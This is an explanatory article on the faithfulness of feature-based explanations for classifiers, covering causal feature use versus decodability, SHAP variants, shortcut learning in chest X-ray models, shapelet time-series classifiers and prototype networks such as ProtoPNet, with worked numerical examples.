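# Do a classifier's discriminative features show what the model uses? The faithfulness of feature-based explanations

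## What does it mean for a model to use a feature?

A classifier is a program that assigns each input to one of a fixed set of classes. A feature-based explanation accounts for a classifier's decision by pointing to properties that the program measured in the input. Hospitals use classifiers to sort chest X-rays into healthy and diseased, and banks use them to sort loan applicants by risk of default. In both settings, people want to know what a decision was based on. Some classifiers seem to make this easy because they work in two stages, and the first stage produces a list of measurements that a person can inspect. Their designers argue that this list shows the real basis of the decision, since the second stage receives nothing else. Whether they are right depends on what it means for a model to use a feature.

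The first stage, the feature extractor φ, turns an input x into a list of numbers φ(x), called the feature values. The second stage, the head h, computes the decision from that list alone, so the whole classifier is f(x) = h(φ(x)).

Suppose a machine in a packing plant separates lemons from limes. A camera photographs each fruit, and the extractor turns the photograph into two numbers. The colour feature is 1 for a yellow fruit and 0 for a green one; the length feature is 1 for a long fruit and 0 for a short one. The head opens the lemon chute or the lime chute using only these two numbers. In many modern classifiers, both stages are part of one neural network, and the features are hundreds of unnamed numbers. Other classifiers use features that a person can picture, such as the distance from a heart recording to a short characteristic stretch of signal (a shapelet) or the similarity of a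 photograph to part of a stored example (a prototype).

### Three meanings of "relies on"

People who say that a model relies on a feature may mean only that the feature is discriminative, that is, its values differ between the classes in the data and so predict the label. Anyone with the dataset can check this without looking at a model. Another meaning is that the feature's value can be recovered from inside the model. Researchers test this with a probe, a small separate classifier trained to read the value from the model's internal numbers. A third meaning, and the only one of these about use, is that changing the feature's value while holding everything else fixed would change the model's output.

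Formally, a head h uses feature i if h(z) ≠ h(z′) for some two lists of feature values, z and z′, that differ only in entry i. The definition covers every list the head could receive, so a head can use a feature even if changing it would not alter the decision on a particular input. Suppose the fruit sorter's head opens the lemon chute for anything that is yellow or long. For a long yellow fruit, changing only the colour or only the length leaves the decision the same. The head still uses both features, because the decision changes when a short yellow fruit is turned green or a long green fruit is made short.

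Baker, Lange and colleagues (2026) draw much the same distinctions in *Use and usability*, a review that spans neuroscience, computer science and philosophy. An internal state can carry information that is relevant to a task and easy to decode, yet have no causal role in what the system does. In one of their examples, a person judges the overall direction of a field of moving dots. The person's nervous system may carry information about the direction of many separate dots and clusters, but only some of the states that carry it contribute to the judgement.

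The kinds of evidence differ accordingly. In *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise*, Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026) sort claims about models by computer scientist Judea Pearl's causal ladder, with correlations on the lowest rung and the effects of deliberate changes on the next. Evidence from one rung does not support a claim on the rung above, so a successful probe does not prove that the model uses the feature. They compare this to two iron filings, one magnetised, that look and weigh the same but respond differently when someone brings a magnet near.

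Experiments on real networks support this, though not uniformly. Huang and Chang (2025), in *Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa*, found information in an object-counting image model that could be recovered but that the model did not use. *Decodability is Not Causality* (2026) reports a similar gap for probes of truthful and deceptive answers. However, *What Do EEG Foundation Models Capture from Human Brain Signals?* (2026) reports broad use, with 50 of 63 named features affecting all three models on at least two tasks.

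### Two models that agree on every training example

Suppose the packing plant trains its sorter on 500 lemons and 500 limes, and every lemon happens to be yellow and long and every lime green and short. The colour and length features then take identical values throughout the training data. Model A's head returns only the colour value, and Model B's head returns only the length value.

Both models sort all 1,000 fruit correctly, and both features separate the classes perfectly. Because the models share an extractor, colour and length are equally recoverable from inside either one. Nothing in the feature values, the labels or the models' answers on these fruit distinguishes A from B. Telling them apart requires setting the two features to conflicting values or reading the formula inside the head. Reading the formula is easy here but hard in a large network.

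| Fruit | Colour | Length | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Typical lemon | 1 | 1 | lemon | lemon |
| Typical lime | 0 | 0 | lime | lime |
| Unripe green lemon | 0 | 1 | lime | lemon |
| Ripe yellow lime | 1 | 0 | lemon | lime |

The explanation "this is a lemon because it is yellow" is therefore true of Model A and false of Model B, even for a typical lemon that both models sort correctly.

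Ross, Hughes and Doshi-Velez (2017), in *Right for the Right Reasons*, built a dataset of this kind and trained networks on it. The images were five-by-five grids of coloured pixels. In one class, the four corner pixels all had the same colour and the middle three pixels of the top row all had different colours. In the other class, neither condition held. Either rule alone classifies every image correctly, so which one a network learns depends on the training procedure. The network learned the corner rule every time it was trained from new random weights. When they added a penalty on its sensitivity to the corner pixels, it learned the top-row rule instead, and over a wide range of intermediate penalty strengths it learned a mixture of the two.

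In ordinary training, which features a network uses depends partly on how easy they are to extract. Hermann and Lampinen (2020), in *What shapes feature representations?*, trained image networks on pictures in which two features each predicted the label perfectly. Probes recovered colour better than shape from the trained networks, and shape better than texture. The order was the same in untrained networks. In some of their other experiments, an easy feature suppressed a harder one that predicted the label better. The evidence about use is indirect because they measured what a probe could recover, but it gives a reason to doubt that a network will use the most discriminative feature in a dataset.

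### Faithful explanations and plausible ones

*Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems* (Jacovi and Goldberg, 2020) distinguishes two qualities of explanations that people often confuse. Faithfulness is how accurately an explanation represents the process by which the model reached its output, and plausibility is how convincing the explanation is to people. The explanation "a lemon because it is yellow" is equally plausible for both fruit sorters but faithful to only one.

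Jacovi and Goldberg use an imaginary system to show why human approval cannot measure faithfulness. The system highlights words in a text to explain a model's answer, but it picks random meaningful words when the answer is right and random punctuation marks when the answer is wrong. People would make better decisions with its help, because sensible-looking highlights accompany the correct answers, but they would learn nothing about how the model works. Jacovi and Goldberg think a plausible but unfaithful explanation could be the worst case in a courtroom, where a judge may assume that a persuasive explanation of a reoffending forecast gives the model's actual grounds. Sun (2026), in *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations*, also distinguishes plausibility from faithfulness and adds utility, meaning whether an explanation helps someone reach a goal. Sun warns that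 unfaithful explanations can hide a model's faults and make users overconfident in it.

"The process by which the model reached its output" has to be made more precise before anyone can test it. Jacovi and Goldberg found that researchers do this by making assumptions, such as that two models make the same predictions if and only if they reason in the same way. Whether this holds for the use of features depends on which inputs the comparison covers. Models A and B agree on every training fruit but use different features. Two heads that agreed on every possible combination of feature values would have to use the same features, by the definition of use above, even if they calculated their outputs differently. Jacovi and Goldberg also object to treating faithfulness as all or nothing. An explanation simplifies, so it will differ from the model somewhere, and they would rather ask how faithful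 it is for a given model, task or region of inputs.

An explanation by design consists of quantities that the model computes on the way to its decision, like the colour value in the fruit sorter, while a post hoc explanation comes from a separate method applied after training. The computer scientist Cynthia Rudin has argued for models that provide explanations by design because their explanations are more faithful. Jacovi and Goldberg answer that a claim that a model is "inherently interpretable" still needs checking. They cite attention weights, the numbers some networks use to weight parts of a text. Researchers assumed these were inherently interpretable until later experiments cast doubt on it. The fruit sorter shows how such a claim can be wrong, because a display of both feature values would contain only quantities that Model A computed, but one of them would have played no part in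 the decision.

### Saliency maps, LIME and SHAP

The best-known post hoc methods produce an attribution, which scores each part of the input by its estimated contribution to the output.

The saliency maps in *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks* (Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman, 2013) show how strongly the score for a class responds to a tiny change in each pixel of an image. The method takes the derivative of the score with respect to each pixel and displays the magnitudes as a picture.

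*Why Should I Trust You?* (Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin, 2016) introduces LIME. The method hides random parts of an input, such as words or image patches, and records the model's output each time. It then fits a linear model to the results, giving more weight to versions closer to the original, and presents the linear model's coefficients as the explanation.

*A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions* (Lundberg and Lee, 2017) introduced SHAP, which uses the Shapley value, a rule from game theory for dividing a joint gain among players. SHAP reveals the features one at a time, measures how much each one changes the model's expected output, and averages these changes over all possible orders.

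Each of these scores depends on choices by the person who computes it, as Sarpong and Commey (2026) stress in their survey, *Local Additive Feature Attribution*. They cite a comparison of six methods on four tasks in which different methods' feature rankings for the same prediction had a median correlation below 0.5. They also warn that an attribution can be read as a causal effect only under assumptions that studies rarely state.

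One such choice in SHAP determines whether it can distinguish Model A from Model B. SHAP computes the expected output for a fruit when only some of its features are given, and there are two ways to fill in the rest. The interventional version draws the missing values from the whole dataset, regardless of the known values. The observational version draws them only from fruit that share the known values.

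If the output is 1 for lemon and 0 for lime, its average is 0.5. For a typical lemon under Model A, the interventional version gives colour a score of 0.5 and length a score of 0, because revealing the colour raises the expected output from 0.5 to 1 and revealing the length never changes it. In the observational version, revealing the length first also raises the expected output to 1, because every long fruit in the data is yellow. The feature revealed first gets the full 0.5, so each feature averages 0.25 over the two orders. Under Model B, the observational scores are also 0.25 each.

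Chen, Janizek and colleagues (2020), in *True to the Model or True to the Data?*, found this effect in health records from 25,535 people. They trained a linear model to predict death within five years from age, income, blood pressure and waist size, but not body mass index. The interventional version gave body mass index no credit. The observational version gave it some, because it correlates with features that the model uses. Chen and colleagues defend both versions for different purposes: the observational version for a biologist who wants to find the genes behind a drug response and so cares about the data, and the interventional version for a rejected loan applicant, who cares about the bank's model. In their loan experiment, changing the features that the interventional version ranked highest lowered the predicted risk of default far more than changing those that the observational version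 ranked highest. The interventional version is therefore the relevant one for questions about which features a model uses.

### When the wrong feature gives the right answer

Early in the COVID-19 pandemic, several groups reported networks that detected the disease accurately in chest X-rays. *AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal* (DeGrave, Janizek and Lee, 2020) examined such systems and found that they relied on confounding factors instead of signs of disease, and that they failed in new hospitals. *Training certified detectives to track down the intrinsic shortcuts* (Zhang, Griner and colleagues, 2023) traced part of the problem to the contrast and sharpness of the images, which depend on the X-ray equipment and its settings. If most of the positive images in a dataset come from one set of machines and most of the negative ones from another, contrast separates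 the classes much as lung damage does. This is the same situation as with the two fruit sorters. If an explanation pointed to the lungs because lung damage distinguishes the sick from the healthy in the data, it would reassure a doctor about a model that was responding to the X-ray equipment.

Accuracy doesn't reveal this if the test data share the flaw. Ross and colleagues put a grey square in a corner of each image in a standard set of handwritten digits, and in the training images the square's shade indicated the digit. Their network reached 99.6% accuracy in training but 55% on test images where the shade was random. Without the squares, the same kind of network scored 96% on its test. DeGrave and colleagues add that even testing on outside data is not enough to ensure that a system relies on the disease. A good explanation can reveal the problem when accuracy doesn't. Ribeiro and colleagues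 had a text classifier that distinguished Christian from atheist newsgroup messages with 94% accuracy, and LIME showed that it relied on words such as "Posting", which occurred in 22% of the training messages, almost all of them in the atheist group. *A Bio-Inspired Framework for Reducing Appearance Bias Dominance and Framing Sensitivity*, a 2026 paper on chest X-rays, still describes accuracy that hides reliance on the wrong cues as a major concern in medical imaging.

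A classifier whose head receives only a list of inspectable features looks like a remedy, because a scanner's contrast seemingly could not affect the decision unless it appeared on the list. The question is whether citing the features on that list shows what the model used.

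## How do classifiers built on subsequences explain their decisions?

Classifiers built on shapelets are a favourable case for the designers' argument, because a person can draw their features and the head may be a single threshold. They work on time series, which are lists of numbers in a fixed order, such as a heart recording or motion sensor readings. A subsequence is an unbroken stretch of such a list. The extractor measures how closely each series matches certain subsequences, called shapelets, and the explanation shows the shapelet and where it matched.

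*Time Series Shapelets* (Ye and Keogh, 2009) introduced the method with the problem of telling two plants apart by their leaves. People so often mistake *Verbena urticifolia* for the stinging nettle, *Urtica dioica*, that they call it "false nettle". Colour and size vary too much within each species to help, the overall outlines differ only slightly, and insects have damaged some of the leaves. Ye and Keogh turned the outline of each leaf into a time series. Giving each leaf the label of the most similar leaf in the training data did not significantly outperform guessing. Using only a short stretch of outline where the stem joins the leaf worked better. The stem meets the leaf at almost a right angle in stinging nettles and at a much shallower angle in false nettles.

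Their classifier stores one shapelet from this region and a distance threshold of 5.1. If any stretch of a new leaf's outline is within that distance of the shapelet, the classifier labels the leaf false nettle; otherwise, it labels the leaf stinging nettle. The extractor computes only the distance, and the head compares it with the threshold.

### How the program finds a shapelet

The program slides a window along every training series and takes every subsequence of a permitted length as a candidate. A series of m points contains m − l + 1 subsequences of length l, so one standard dataset of 200 series, each with 275 points, yields 7,480,200 candidates of three points or more.

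For each candidate S, the program computes a distance to every training series T. It compares S with each window of T that has the same length, adds up the squared differences between paired points, and keeps the smallest total:

d(T, S) = min over p of Σᵢ (Tₚ₊ᵢ₋₁ − Sᵢ)²

Comparing the candidate (1, 3, 1) with each three-value window of the series (2, 1, 4, 1, 2, 2) gives sums of squared differences of 14, 1, 14 and 2. The distance is the smallest of these, 1. The position of the best match does not affect the feature's value.

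A good candidate is close to most series of one class and far from most series of the other. The program checks this using entropy, a measure of how mixed a group is. If a fraction p of a group belongs to class A and a fraction q to class B, the entropy is −p log₂ p − q log₂ q. It is 0 for a group with only one class and 1 bit for an even mixture. The information gain of a split is the entropy before it minus the average entropy of the two resulting groups, weighted by their sizes.

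Suppose there are ten series, five from each class, so the entropy is 1 bit. Four series from class A lie within a certain distance of a candidate, and the other six, one from A and five from B, lie farther away. The near group has an entropy of 0, and the far group has an entropy of −(1/6) log₂(1/6) − (5/6) log₂(5/6), or about 0.65. The average weighted by group size is 0.6 × 0.65, or about 0.39, so the gain is about 0.61 bits. A candidate that put three A's and two B's on one side and two A's and three B's on the other would gain only about 0.03 bits.

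The program sorts the series by their distance to the candidate, tries a threshold midway between each pair of neighbours, and keeps the threshold with the highest gain. The candidate with the highest gain becomes the shapelet. If one threshold does not separate the classes, the program builds a decision tree by searching again within each resulting group. Ye and Keogh's tree for heraldic shields first separates out the Polish shields, then distinguishes the Spanish from the French by the Spanish shields' semicircular base. Spanish and French shields both have right-angled top corners, so a shapelet of those corners would not have separated them.

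Several candidates often tie for the highest gain, especially in small datasets. Ye and Keogh suggest choosing the longest, the shortest, or the one that leaves the widest gap between the classes. The other candidates separate the training classes as well as the chosen one, but the finished classifier never computes a distance to them. They are discriminative features that the model does not use, like length in the fruit sorter that decides by colour.

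### Decisions made by the absence of a match

The classifier labels a leaf false nettle when a stretch of its outline comes within a distance of 5.1 of the shapelet. This rule explains the decision exactly because the classifier uses no other measurement. A drawing can show which stretch matched.

A "stinging nettle" label is different because it rests on the absence of a match. The classifier tests only for the shape found on false nettles, so it would label an oak leaf a stinging nettle if the leaf lacked that shape. Ye and Keogh summarise their shapelet by saying that the stinging nettle's stem joins the leaf at almost 90 degrees. This is true of the plants, but the classifier does not test for it, so "a stinging nettle, because the stem meets the leaf at a right angle" is a plausible explanation but not a faithful one. A faithful explanation would be that no part of the outline came close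 enough to the false-nettle shape. No single place on the leaf can illustrate this, since a close match anywhere would have reversed the decision.

The same thing happens in GunPoint, a much-studied set of recordings of actors' hand movements, in which the actor either draws a gun or makes a similar movement without one. Ye and Keogh's tree contains one shapelet, a small dip near the end of the recording. They attribute it to an empty hand swinging slightly too far as it returns to the actor's side, whereas an actor with a gun feels for the holster and lowers the hand more carefully. The tree classified 93.3% of the test recordings correctly. It labels a recording "gun" whenever it finds no close match to the dip, so it could give that label to an unarmed person who lowered a hand slowly. Ye and Keogh mention surveillance as a field where their method's speed could matter, but an explanation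 that described the holster would be seriously misleading there.

### From one shapelet to a table of distances

A decision tree is easy to follow but often less accurate than other classifiers. *A Shapelet Transform for Time Series Classification* (Lines, Davis and colleagues, 2012) therefore separated the search for shapelets from the choice of classifier, and *Classification of time series by shapelet transformation* (Hills, Lines and colleagues, 2014) developed the method further. The program searches the training data once and keeps the k best shapelets, discarding any that overlap a better one from the same series. It then replaces each series with a row of k numbers, its distances to the k shapelets. Any ordinary classifier can learn from the resulting table.

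Lines and colleagues compared eight classifiers on 26 datasets. The original shapelet tree had an average rank of 6.27, where 1 is best. A linear support vector machine, which uses a weighted sum of the distances, had the best average rank, 2.8. On GunPoint, its accuracy was 100%, compared with 89.3% for their version of the tree.

The gain in accuracy made the explanation longer. In that comparison the number of shapelets was half the number of points in a series, or 75 for GunPoint. Lines and colleagues acknowledge that a tree is easier to understand than a support vector machine. They draw the ten best shapelets for GunPoint to show what the method found. One group comes from when the arm rises and the other from when it drops. The five best are all very similar to the dip in Ye and Keogh's tree.

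The program ranks these shapelets by how well they separate the classes, before any head is trained. A drawing of the top ten therefore describes the recordings and would be the same whichever classifier followed. To learn what a particular model uses, a person has to examine its head. If the head is linear, this means reading the weights and their signs. When a high score favours class A, a negative weight on a distance means that a close match counts towards A, and a positive weight means that a poor match does. Near-duplicate shapelets make the weights harder to interpret, because the head can divide its weight among five versions of the same dip and make each look unimportant.

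### Symbols and a sparse head

Another family of classifiers represents a series as a string of symbols. The best-known method, symbolic aggregate approximation (SAX), averages the series over short segments and assigns each average a letter according to its size. The features are short strings of letters, and the head is often linear and gives each string a weight. A program can highlight the stretch of signal that produced a string. But many different stretches produce the same string, as Le Naour, Agoua and colleagues (2023) point out in *Interpretable time series neural representation for classification purposes*, so the string does not show exactly what pattern the model has learned.

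Le Naour and colleagues trained a neural network to compress each series into a string of symbols from an alphabet of 32 and to reconstruct the series from it. The reconstructing half can turn any short string back into a curve that a person can view. They trained several such networks for each dataset, some capturing fine detail and others broad shapes. Each feature is 1 if a certain string of one or two symbols occurs in the series and 0 otherwise. The head is a logistic regression, which adds up the weights of the strings that are present and converts the total into a probability. A penalty during training pushes as many weights as possible to exactly zero.

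The head does not use a feature whose weight is exactly zero. GunPoint yielded 1,126 features. Separate regressions at five levels of detail gave non-zero weights to 110 of them, and a final regression on those 110 kept 21. The other 89 received weights when the head had fewer features to choose from, but the final model does not use them. The final model classified 94% of the test recordings correctly. Across 25 datasets, the method averaged 79.3% accuracy, compared with 76.4% for a method that learns its shapelets.

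The absence of a pattern can also determine the classification here. In the GunPoint model, a positive total means "no gun", and the total starts at 5.13 before the head adds any weights. Five of the six most important strings have negative weights, so they count as evidence of a gun. A recording that contained none of the 21 strings would keep the starting total of 5.13, and the model would classify it as "no gun". Ye and Keogh's tree defaults to "gun" instead.

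### Shapelets fitted by gradient descent

Searching for shapelets is slow. The original search takes time on the order of n²m⁴ for n series of m points, so doubling the length of the series multiplies the time by about sixteen (Bostrom, Bagnall and Lines, 2016, *Evaluating Improvements to the Shapelet Transform*). Grabocka, Schilling and colleagues (2014), in *Learning Time-Series Shapelets*, avoided the search by treating every point of every shapelet as an adjustable number, like the weights in the head. Their method did significantly better than 13 others on 28 datasets.

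Grabocka, in *Time-series Classification*, a set of lecture slides, gives the formulas. If Mᵢₖ is the distance from series i to shapelet k, the head computes the score

ŷᵢ = w₀ + Σₖ wₖ Mᵢₖ

and converts it into a probability that the series belongs to class 1. A loss function measures how badly these probabilities fit the labels. Gradient descent then reduces the loss in many small steps, changing the weights and the shapelets together.

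Suppose a shapelet's weight is negative, so that a close match counts towards class 1. A training step on a class 1 series moves the shapelet towards the stretch of that series it matches best, which reduces the distance and raises the score. A step on a class 0 series moves the shapelet away from its best match. The loss has no term that keeps the shapelet similar to a real piece of a series, and the steps away from class 0 series can give it a shape that never occurs in the data.

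In *Learning Interpretable Shapelets for Time Series Classification through Adversarial Regularization*, Wang, Emonet and colleagues (2019) drew the most discriminative learned shapelets over the training series that they matched best. Many of the shapelets looked nothing like those series. Wang and colleagues argue that such shapelets make it hard to tell what behaviour in a series triggered the decision.

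Their remedy borrows from generative adversarial networks, in which one network learns to produce realistic data by trying to fool another. Wang and colleagues train a classifier whose adjustable filters serve as shapelets, along with a second network, the discriminator, that learns to tell those shapelets from real pieces of training series. Each round of training has three steps:

1. The classifier's weights and shapelets change so as to predict the labels better.
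2. The discriminator changes so as to distinguish shapelets from real pieces better.
3. The shapelets change so as to make the discriminator's task harder.

After 8,000 rounds, the shapelets in their examples follow the real series much more closely. Wang and colleagues tested the method on 85 datasets. Its average accuracy was 0.76, against 0.77 for the method of Grabocka and colleagues and 0.80 for the same classifier without the discriminator. The last comparison is the better measure of how much realism reduces accuracy, about four percentage points, because only the regularisation differs. The effect varied widely between datasets. On Adiac, which has 37 classes, accuracy fell from 0.77 to 0.40, while on ECG200, a small set of heartbeats, it rose from 0.89 to 0.92.

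In *Generalised Interpretable Shapelets for Irregular Time Series*, Kidger, Morrill and Lyons (2020) achieve a similar effect without a second network. They add a penalty to the loss equal to the distance from each shapelet to the nearest training series, so that every shapelet has to resemble part of at least one real series. On handwritten digits, the shapelets showed that the direction in which the bottom loop curls can distinguish a 5 from a 6.

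### Is a realistic shapelet more faithful?

A small example helps show how realism differs from faithfulness. Suppose every series is 0 except for one spike, of height 1 in class A and 2 in class B. Let a shapelet be a single value, and let its distance to a series be the smallest absolute difference between that value and any point of the series. One model has the shapelet 10 and predicts class B if the distance is below a threshold of 8.5. Another has the shapelet 2 and a threshold of 0.5.

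| Height of spike | Distance to 10 | Label from first model | Distance to 2 | Label from second model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 9 | A | 1 | A |
| 2 | 8 | B | 0 | B |
| 5 | 5 | B | 2 | A |

Both models classify the training data perfectly. The first model's shapelet, 10, looks like nothing in the data, while the second's, 2, is a real value from class B. Yet "the distance to 10 was 8, which is below 8.5" and "the distance to 2 was 0" are both exact accounts of the models' decisions, so neither is more faithful than the other. The models do behave differently, however. The first responds to any spike between 1.5 and 18.5 and the second only to spikes between 1.5 and 2.5, so only the first responds to the spike of height 5.

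Training with Wang and colleagues' discriminator therefore produces a different model as well as more realistic shapelets, and that model may respond differently to new series. Using its shapelets to explain the model trained without the discriminator would be unfaithful, however realistic they looked.

Realistic shapelets do make people more likely to interpret a picture correctly, because someone who sees a shapelet drawn over a series will probably conclude that the series contains that shape. For the shapelet 10, that conclusion is wrong for every series in the data, and for the shapelet 2, it is right for every series in class B. The reader still needs the distance to know whether the series matched, and the weight to know whether the match counted for or against a class.

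The matching score also has to measure resemblance, but in Wang and colleagues' classifier it does so only loosely. Their network multiplies each point of the shapelet by the corresponding point of the series and adds up the products, rather than computing a distance, and they treat a higher total as a closer match. With the shapelet (1, 3, 1), an exact copy scores 1 + 9 + 1 = 11, but the flat stretch (4, 4, 4) scores 4 + 12 + 4 = 20. Even a realistic shapelet can therefore respond more strongly to a stretch that does not look like it. Their evidence that the shapelets explain decisions consists of pictures and plots. They also display only the two or three most influential shapelets for a decision, although the classifier has 120 in a two-class problem.

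### Selecting different segments for each series

All these methods compare every series with the same fixed set of shapelets. Lee, Lee and Lee (2026), in *INSHAPE*, object that such shapelets often fit individual series poorly and that a table of distances discards the order of the patterns. To demonstrate the second problem, they built a dataset in which an upward peak came before a downward one in one class and after it in the other. Four shapelet methods using shapelets the length of one peak scored between 52% and 53%, barely better than guessing. Shapelets long enough to span both peaks could solve the task, but the explanation would no longer isolate the parts that mattered.

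INSHAPE selects segments separately for each series. The PELT algorithm first cuts the series where its statistical behaviour changes. A small network, the selector, then gives each segment a probability of being kept, and during training a random draw with that probability decides whether it stays. INSHAPE replaces dropped segments with zeros, so the others keep their original positions. A second network, the predictor, classifies what remains. The two networks train together on a loss that penalises both wrong labels and keeping too much of the series. Lee and colleagues call the kept segments instance-level shapelets, although they are pieces of the series itself and the model computes no distance to them.

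On 128 datasets with one variable, INSHAPE had an average accuracy of 0.8405, higher than all six shapelet methods in the comparison. It kept an average of 2.4 segments, which covered 49% of the series. On 30 datasets with several variables, its accuracy was 0.7429, and it kept 1.5 segments that covered 55%. Another method, which bases its decisions partly on the less important segments as well, scored 0.8400 on the 128 datasets, so discarding about half of each series apparently had little effect on accuracy.

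Lee and colleagues also tested how accurate three earlier methods remain when restricted to their three most heavily weighted shapelets, the few that an explanation would normally show. Average accuracy fell from 0.63 to 0.40 for one method, from 0.72 to 0.34 for another and from 0.74 to 0.42 for the third. Some of the drop was unavoidable, since one of the datasets has 60 classes and distances to three shapelets can hardly separate that many. Still, the drop is large enough to show that the top three shapelets leave out much of what these models use. Showing all the shapelets is little better, because in two of the three methods they cover about 98% of the series.

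In another test, Lee and colleagues grouped similar segments from the whole training set and averaged each group into one typical pattern. They then replaced every selected segment with the nearest typical pattern, set the rest of the series to zero, and ran the classifier again. Accuracy on 18 datasets was 0.8145, against 0.7876 for the best rival. With the original segments, the model averaged 0.8677 in their other experiments on 18 datasets, so the typical patterns preserve most of its accuracy. Lee and colleagues present this as a test of faithfulness, but it measures agreement with the correct labels. A faithful substitute should reproduce the model's own outputs, including its mistakes.

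For heartbeats, the typical patterns reportedly lie in or near the QRS complex, the sharp spike that cardiologists examine to recognise abnormal beats. This makes the explanations more plausible to a cardiologist. It is weaker evidence of what the model uses, because a classifier could select the right region but respond to something in it that has no medical meaning.

INSHAPE's stronger claim is that the prediction depends only on the selected segments. This is true of the predictor once the selection is fixed, because it receives zeros everywhere else. But the system as a whole also depends on the dropped segments, since changing one could move the cuts or lead the selector to keep it, and the positions of the zeros are part of the predictor's input. The predictor is also a deep convolutional network, which is much more complicated than Ye and Keogh's threshold. With that threshold, a leaf's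 distance of 4.8 from the shapelet shows both what the classifier measured and why it assigned the label. A highlighted segment in INSHAPE shows where the predictor had data, but not whether it responded to the segment's height, slope or distance from the next segment.

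## How do prototype networks explain their decisions?

Prototype networks pair a deep network with a head almost as simple as Ye and Keogh's threshold. The deep network acts as the extractor and measures how similar parts of the input are to stored examples. The head multiplies each similarity score by a weight and adds up the results. Most of these networks classify images, the subject of 42 of the 53 papers that Elhadri, Michalski and colleagues (2025) reviewed in *This looks like what?*

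A birdwatcher might say a bird is a clay-coloured sparrow because its head and wing bars look like those of a typical one. ProtoPNet, which Chen, Li and colleagues (2018) introduced in *This Looks Like That*, similarly compares a new photograph with pieces of its training photographs. They trained it on CUB-200, a standard collection of photographs of 200 bird species. They contrast it with post hoc methods such as saliency maps because its explanations are "actually used during classification".

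### How ProtoPNet scores a photograph

ProtoPNet begins with a backbone, a convolutional network that applies the same small filters across the whole image. The backbone turns a 224 by 224 pixel photograph into a 7 by 7 grid. Each cell holds a patch vector, a list of 128, 256 or 512 numbers computed for that place in the photograph.

A prototype is a vector of the same length. Each species has ten, so the network has 2,000. For each prototype p and patch vector z, the network computes a squared distance, d², just as the shapelet program does for a shapelet and a window. It then converts the distance into a similarity score:

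s = log((d² + 1) / (d² + ε))

The small constant ε keeps the score finite when the distance is zero. If ε is 0.0001, a perfect match scores 9.2, a squared distance of 0.1 scores 2.4, a squared distance of 1 scores 0.7, and a squared distance of 10 scores 0.1. The score rises steeply for very close matches and never reaches zero for poor ones.

Each prototype now has 49 scores, one per cell. Only the highest score, called the prototype's activation, goes to the head. As with shapelets, the position of the best match does not affect the feature's value.

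The classification head scores each species by taking a weighted sum of all 2,000 activations, and predicts the species with the highest score. For a photograph of a red-bellied woodpecker, Chen and colleagues report an activation of 6.499 for a prototype of that species' head and 4.392 for a prototype of its wing. With weights of 1, these two prototypes would add about 10.9 points to the woodpecker's score.

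ProtoPNet's accuracy ranged from 76.1% to 80.2% across six backbones, compared with 74.6% to 82.3% for the same backbones without prototypes. Adding prototypes lowered accuracy by at most 3.5 percentage points, and with two of the backbones it raised accuracy.

### Why each prototype has to match a real patch

Training begins with a fixed head, in which each prototype has a weight of 1 for its own species and −0.5 for every other species. Gradient descent adjusts the backbone and the prototypes together to reduce a loss with three parts. The first penalises wrong labels, the second pulls at least one patch vector of each training photograph towards a prototype of that photograph's species, and the third pushes patch vectors away from the prototypes of other species.

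After this stage, a prototype is a list of 512 internal numbers that need not correspond to any photograph. Shapelets fitted by gradient descent had a similar problem, but a person could draw them, which isn't possible with these prototypes. An earlier prototype network had a decoder, a second network that turned its prototypes back into pictures, but Chen and colleagues note that it failed to produce realistic pictures when trained on natural images.

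ProtoPNet needs no decoder because of a step called projection, which replaces each prototype with the nearest patch vector from the training photographs of the same species. The prototype is then identical to the vector that the backbone computes for a real patch, so an explanation can display that patch. The two vectors remain identical in the finished network because the last stage of training changes only the head.

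The claim "this looks like that" depends on projection, which ties each prototype to an actual training patch. Without projection, a designer could still display the training patch most similar to a prototype, but the network would compare new photographs with the prototype's vector rather than the patch's. Chen and colleagues criticise a similar practice in other networks, where people find the image patches that most strongly activate a filter and treat them as its prototypes. Those patches play no part in the computation, so the explanations are not always faithful. With projection, the network uses the displayed patch's own vector in the distance formula. This does not establish which properties of the patch affect the score, and Sacha, Jura and colleagues (2023) warn in *Interpretability Benchmark for Evaluating Spatial Misalignment of Prototypical Parts Explanations* that the score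 can depend on pixels outside the displayed region.

Projection also changes the model, since moving a prototype changes its distance to every patch. Chen and colleagues prove a limit on how much this can change the scores when the head has weights of 1 for a prototype's own species and 0 for all others. If each species has m prototypes and none moves farther than a distance set by δ, a number between 0 and 1, the score of the correct species falls by at most m log((1 + δ)(2 − δ)), and no other score rises by more than that. A correct prediction therefore stays correct if its lead is at least twice this limit. With ten prototypes per species, the lead must be roughly 14 to 16 points, whatever the value of δ, so the theorem covers only predictions with a large lead. It concerns accuracy rather than faithfulness, because the explanation describes the model after projection.

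In the last stage, a penalty shrinks the weights between each prototype and species other than its own towards zero. This is meant to make the network rely less on elimination, where it labels a bird as one species because part of the bird does not look like another.

### The same top prototype, a different class

Elhadri and colleagues list three reasons people regard ProtoPNet as inherently interpretable: the head is a simple linear model, the decision depends only on the prototypes, and the prototypes represent meaningful parts of the data. But the decision depends on all 2,000 prototype activations, while an explanation typically shows about ten.

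*Formal Abductive Latent Explanations for Prototype-Based Networks* (Soria, Chihani and colleagues, 2025) illustrates the problem with an imaginary network that distinguishes emperor penguins from royal penguins. The network has five prototypes, which the paper names only to make the example easier to follow.

| Prototype | Weight for emperor | Weight for royal | Activation, image 1 | Activation, image 2 |
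|---|---|---|---|---|
| Emperor's beak | 10 | 0 | 1 | 6 |
| Emperor's yellow neck patch | 10 | 0 | 3 | 7 |
| Black back and white belly | 7 | 5 | 1 | 1 |
| Royal's beak | 0 | 10 | 8 | 8 |
| Royal's yellow crests | 0 | 15 | 2 | 2 |

For image 1, the emperor's score is 10 × 1 + 10 × 3 + 7 × 1 = 47, and the royal's is 5 × 1 + 10 × 8 + 15 × 2 = 115, so the network classifies the bird as a royal penguin. An explanation that shows only the prototype with the highest activation would be "a royal penguin, because the beak looks like a royal penguin's".

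For image 2, the royal's beak still has the highest activation, at 8, and the royal's score is still 115. But the emperor's score is now 137, so the network classifies the bird as an emperor penguin. The same explanation fits both images, even though the network classifies them differently.

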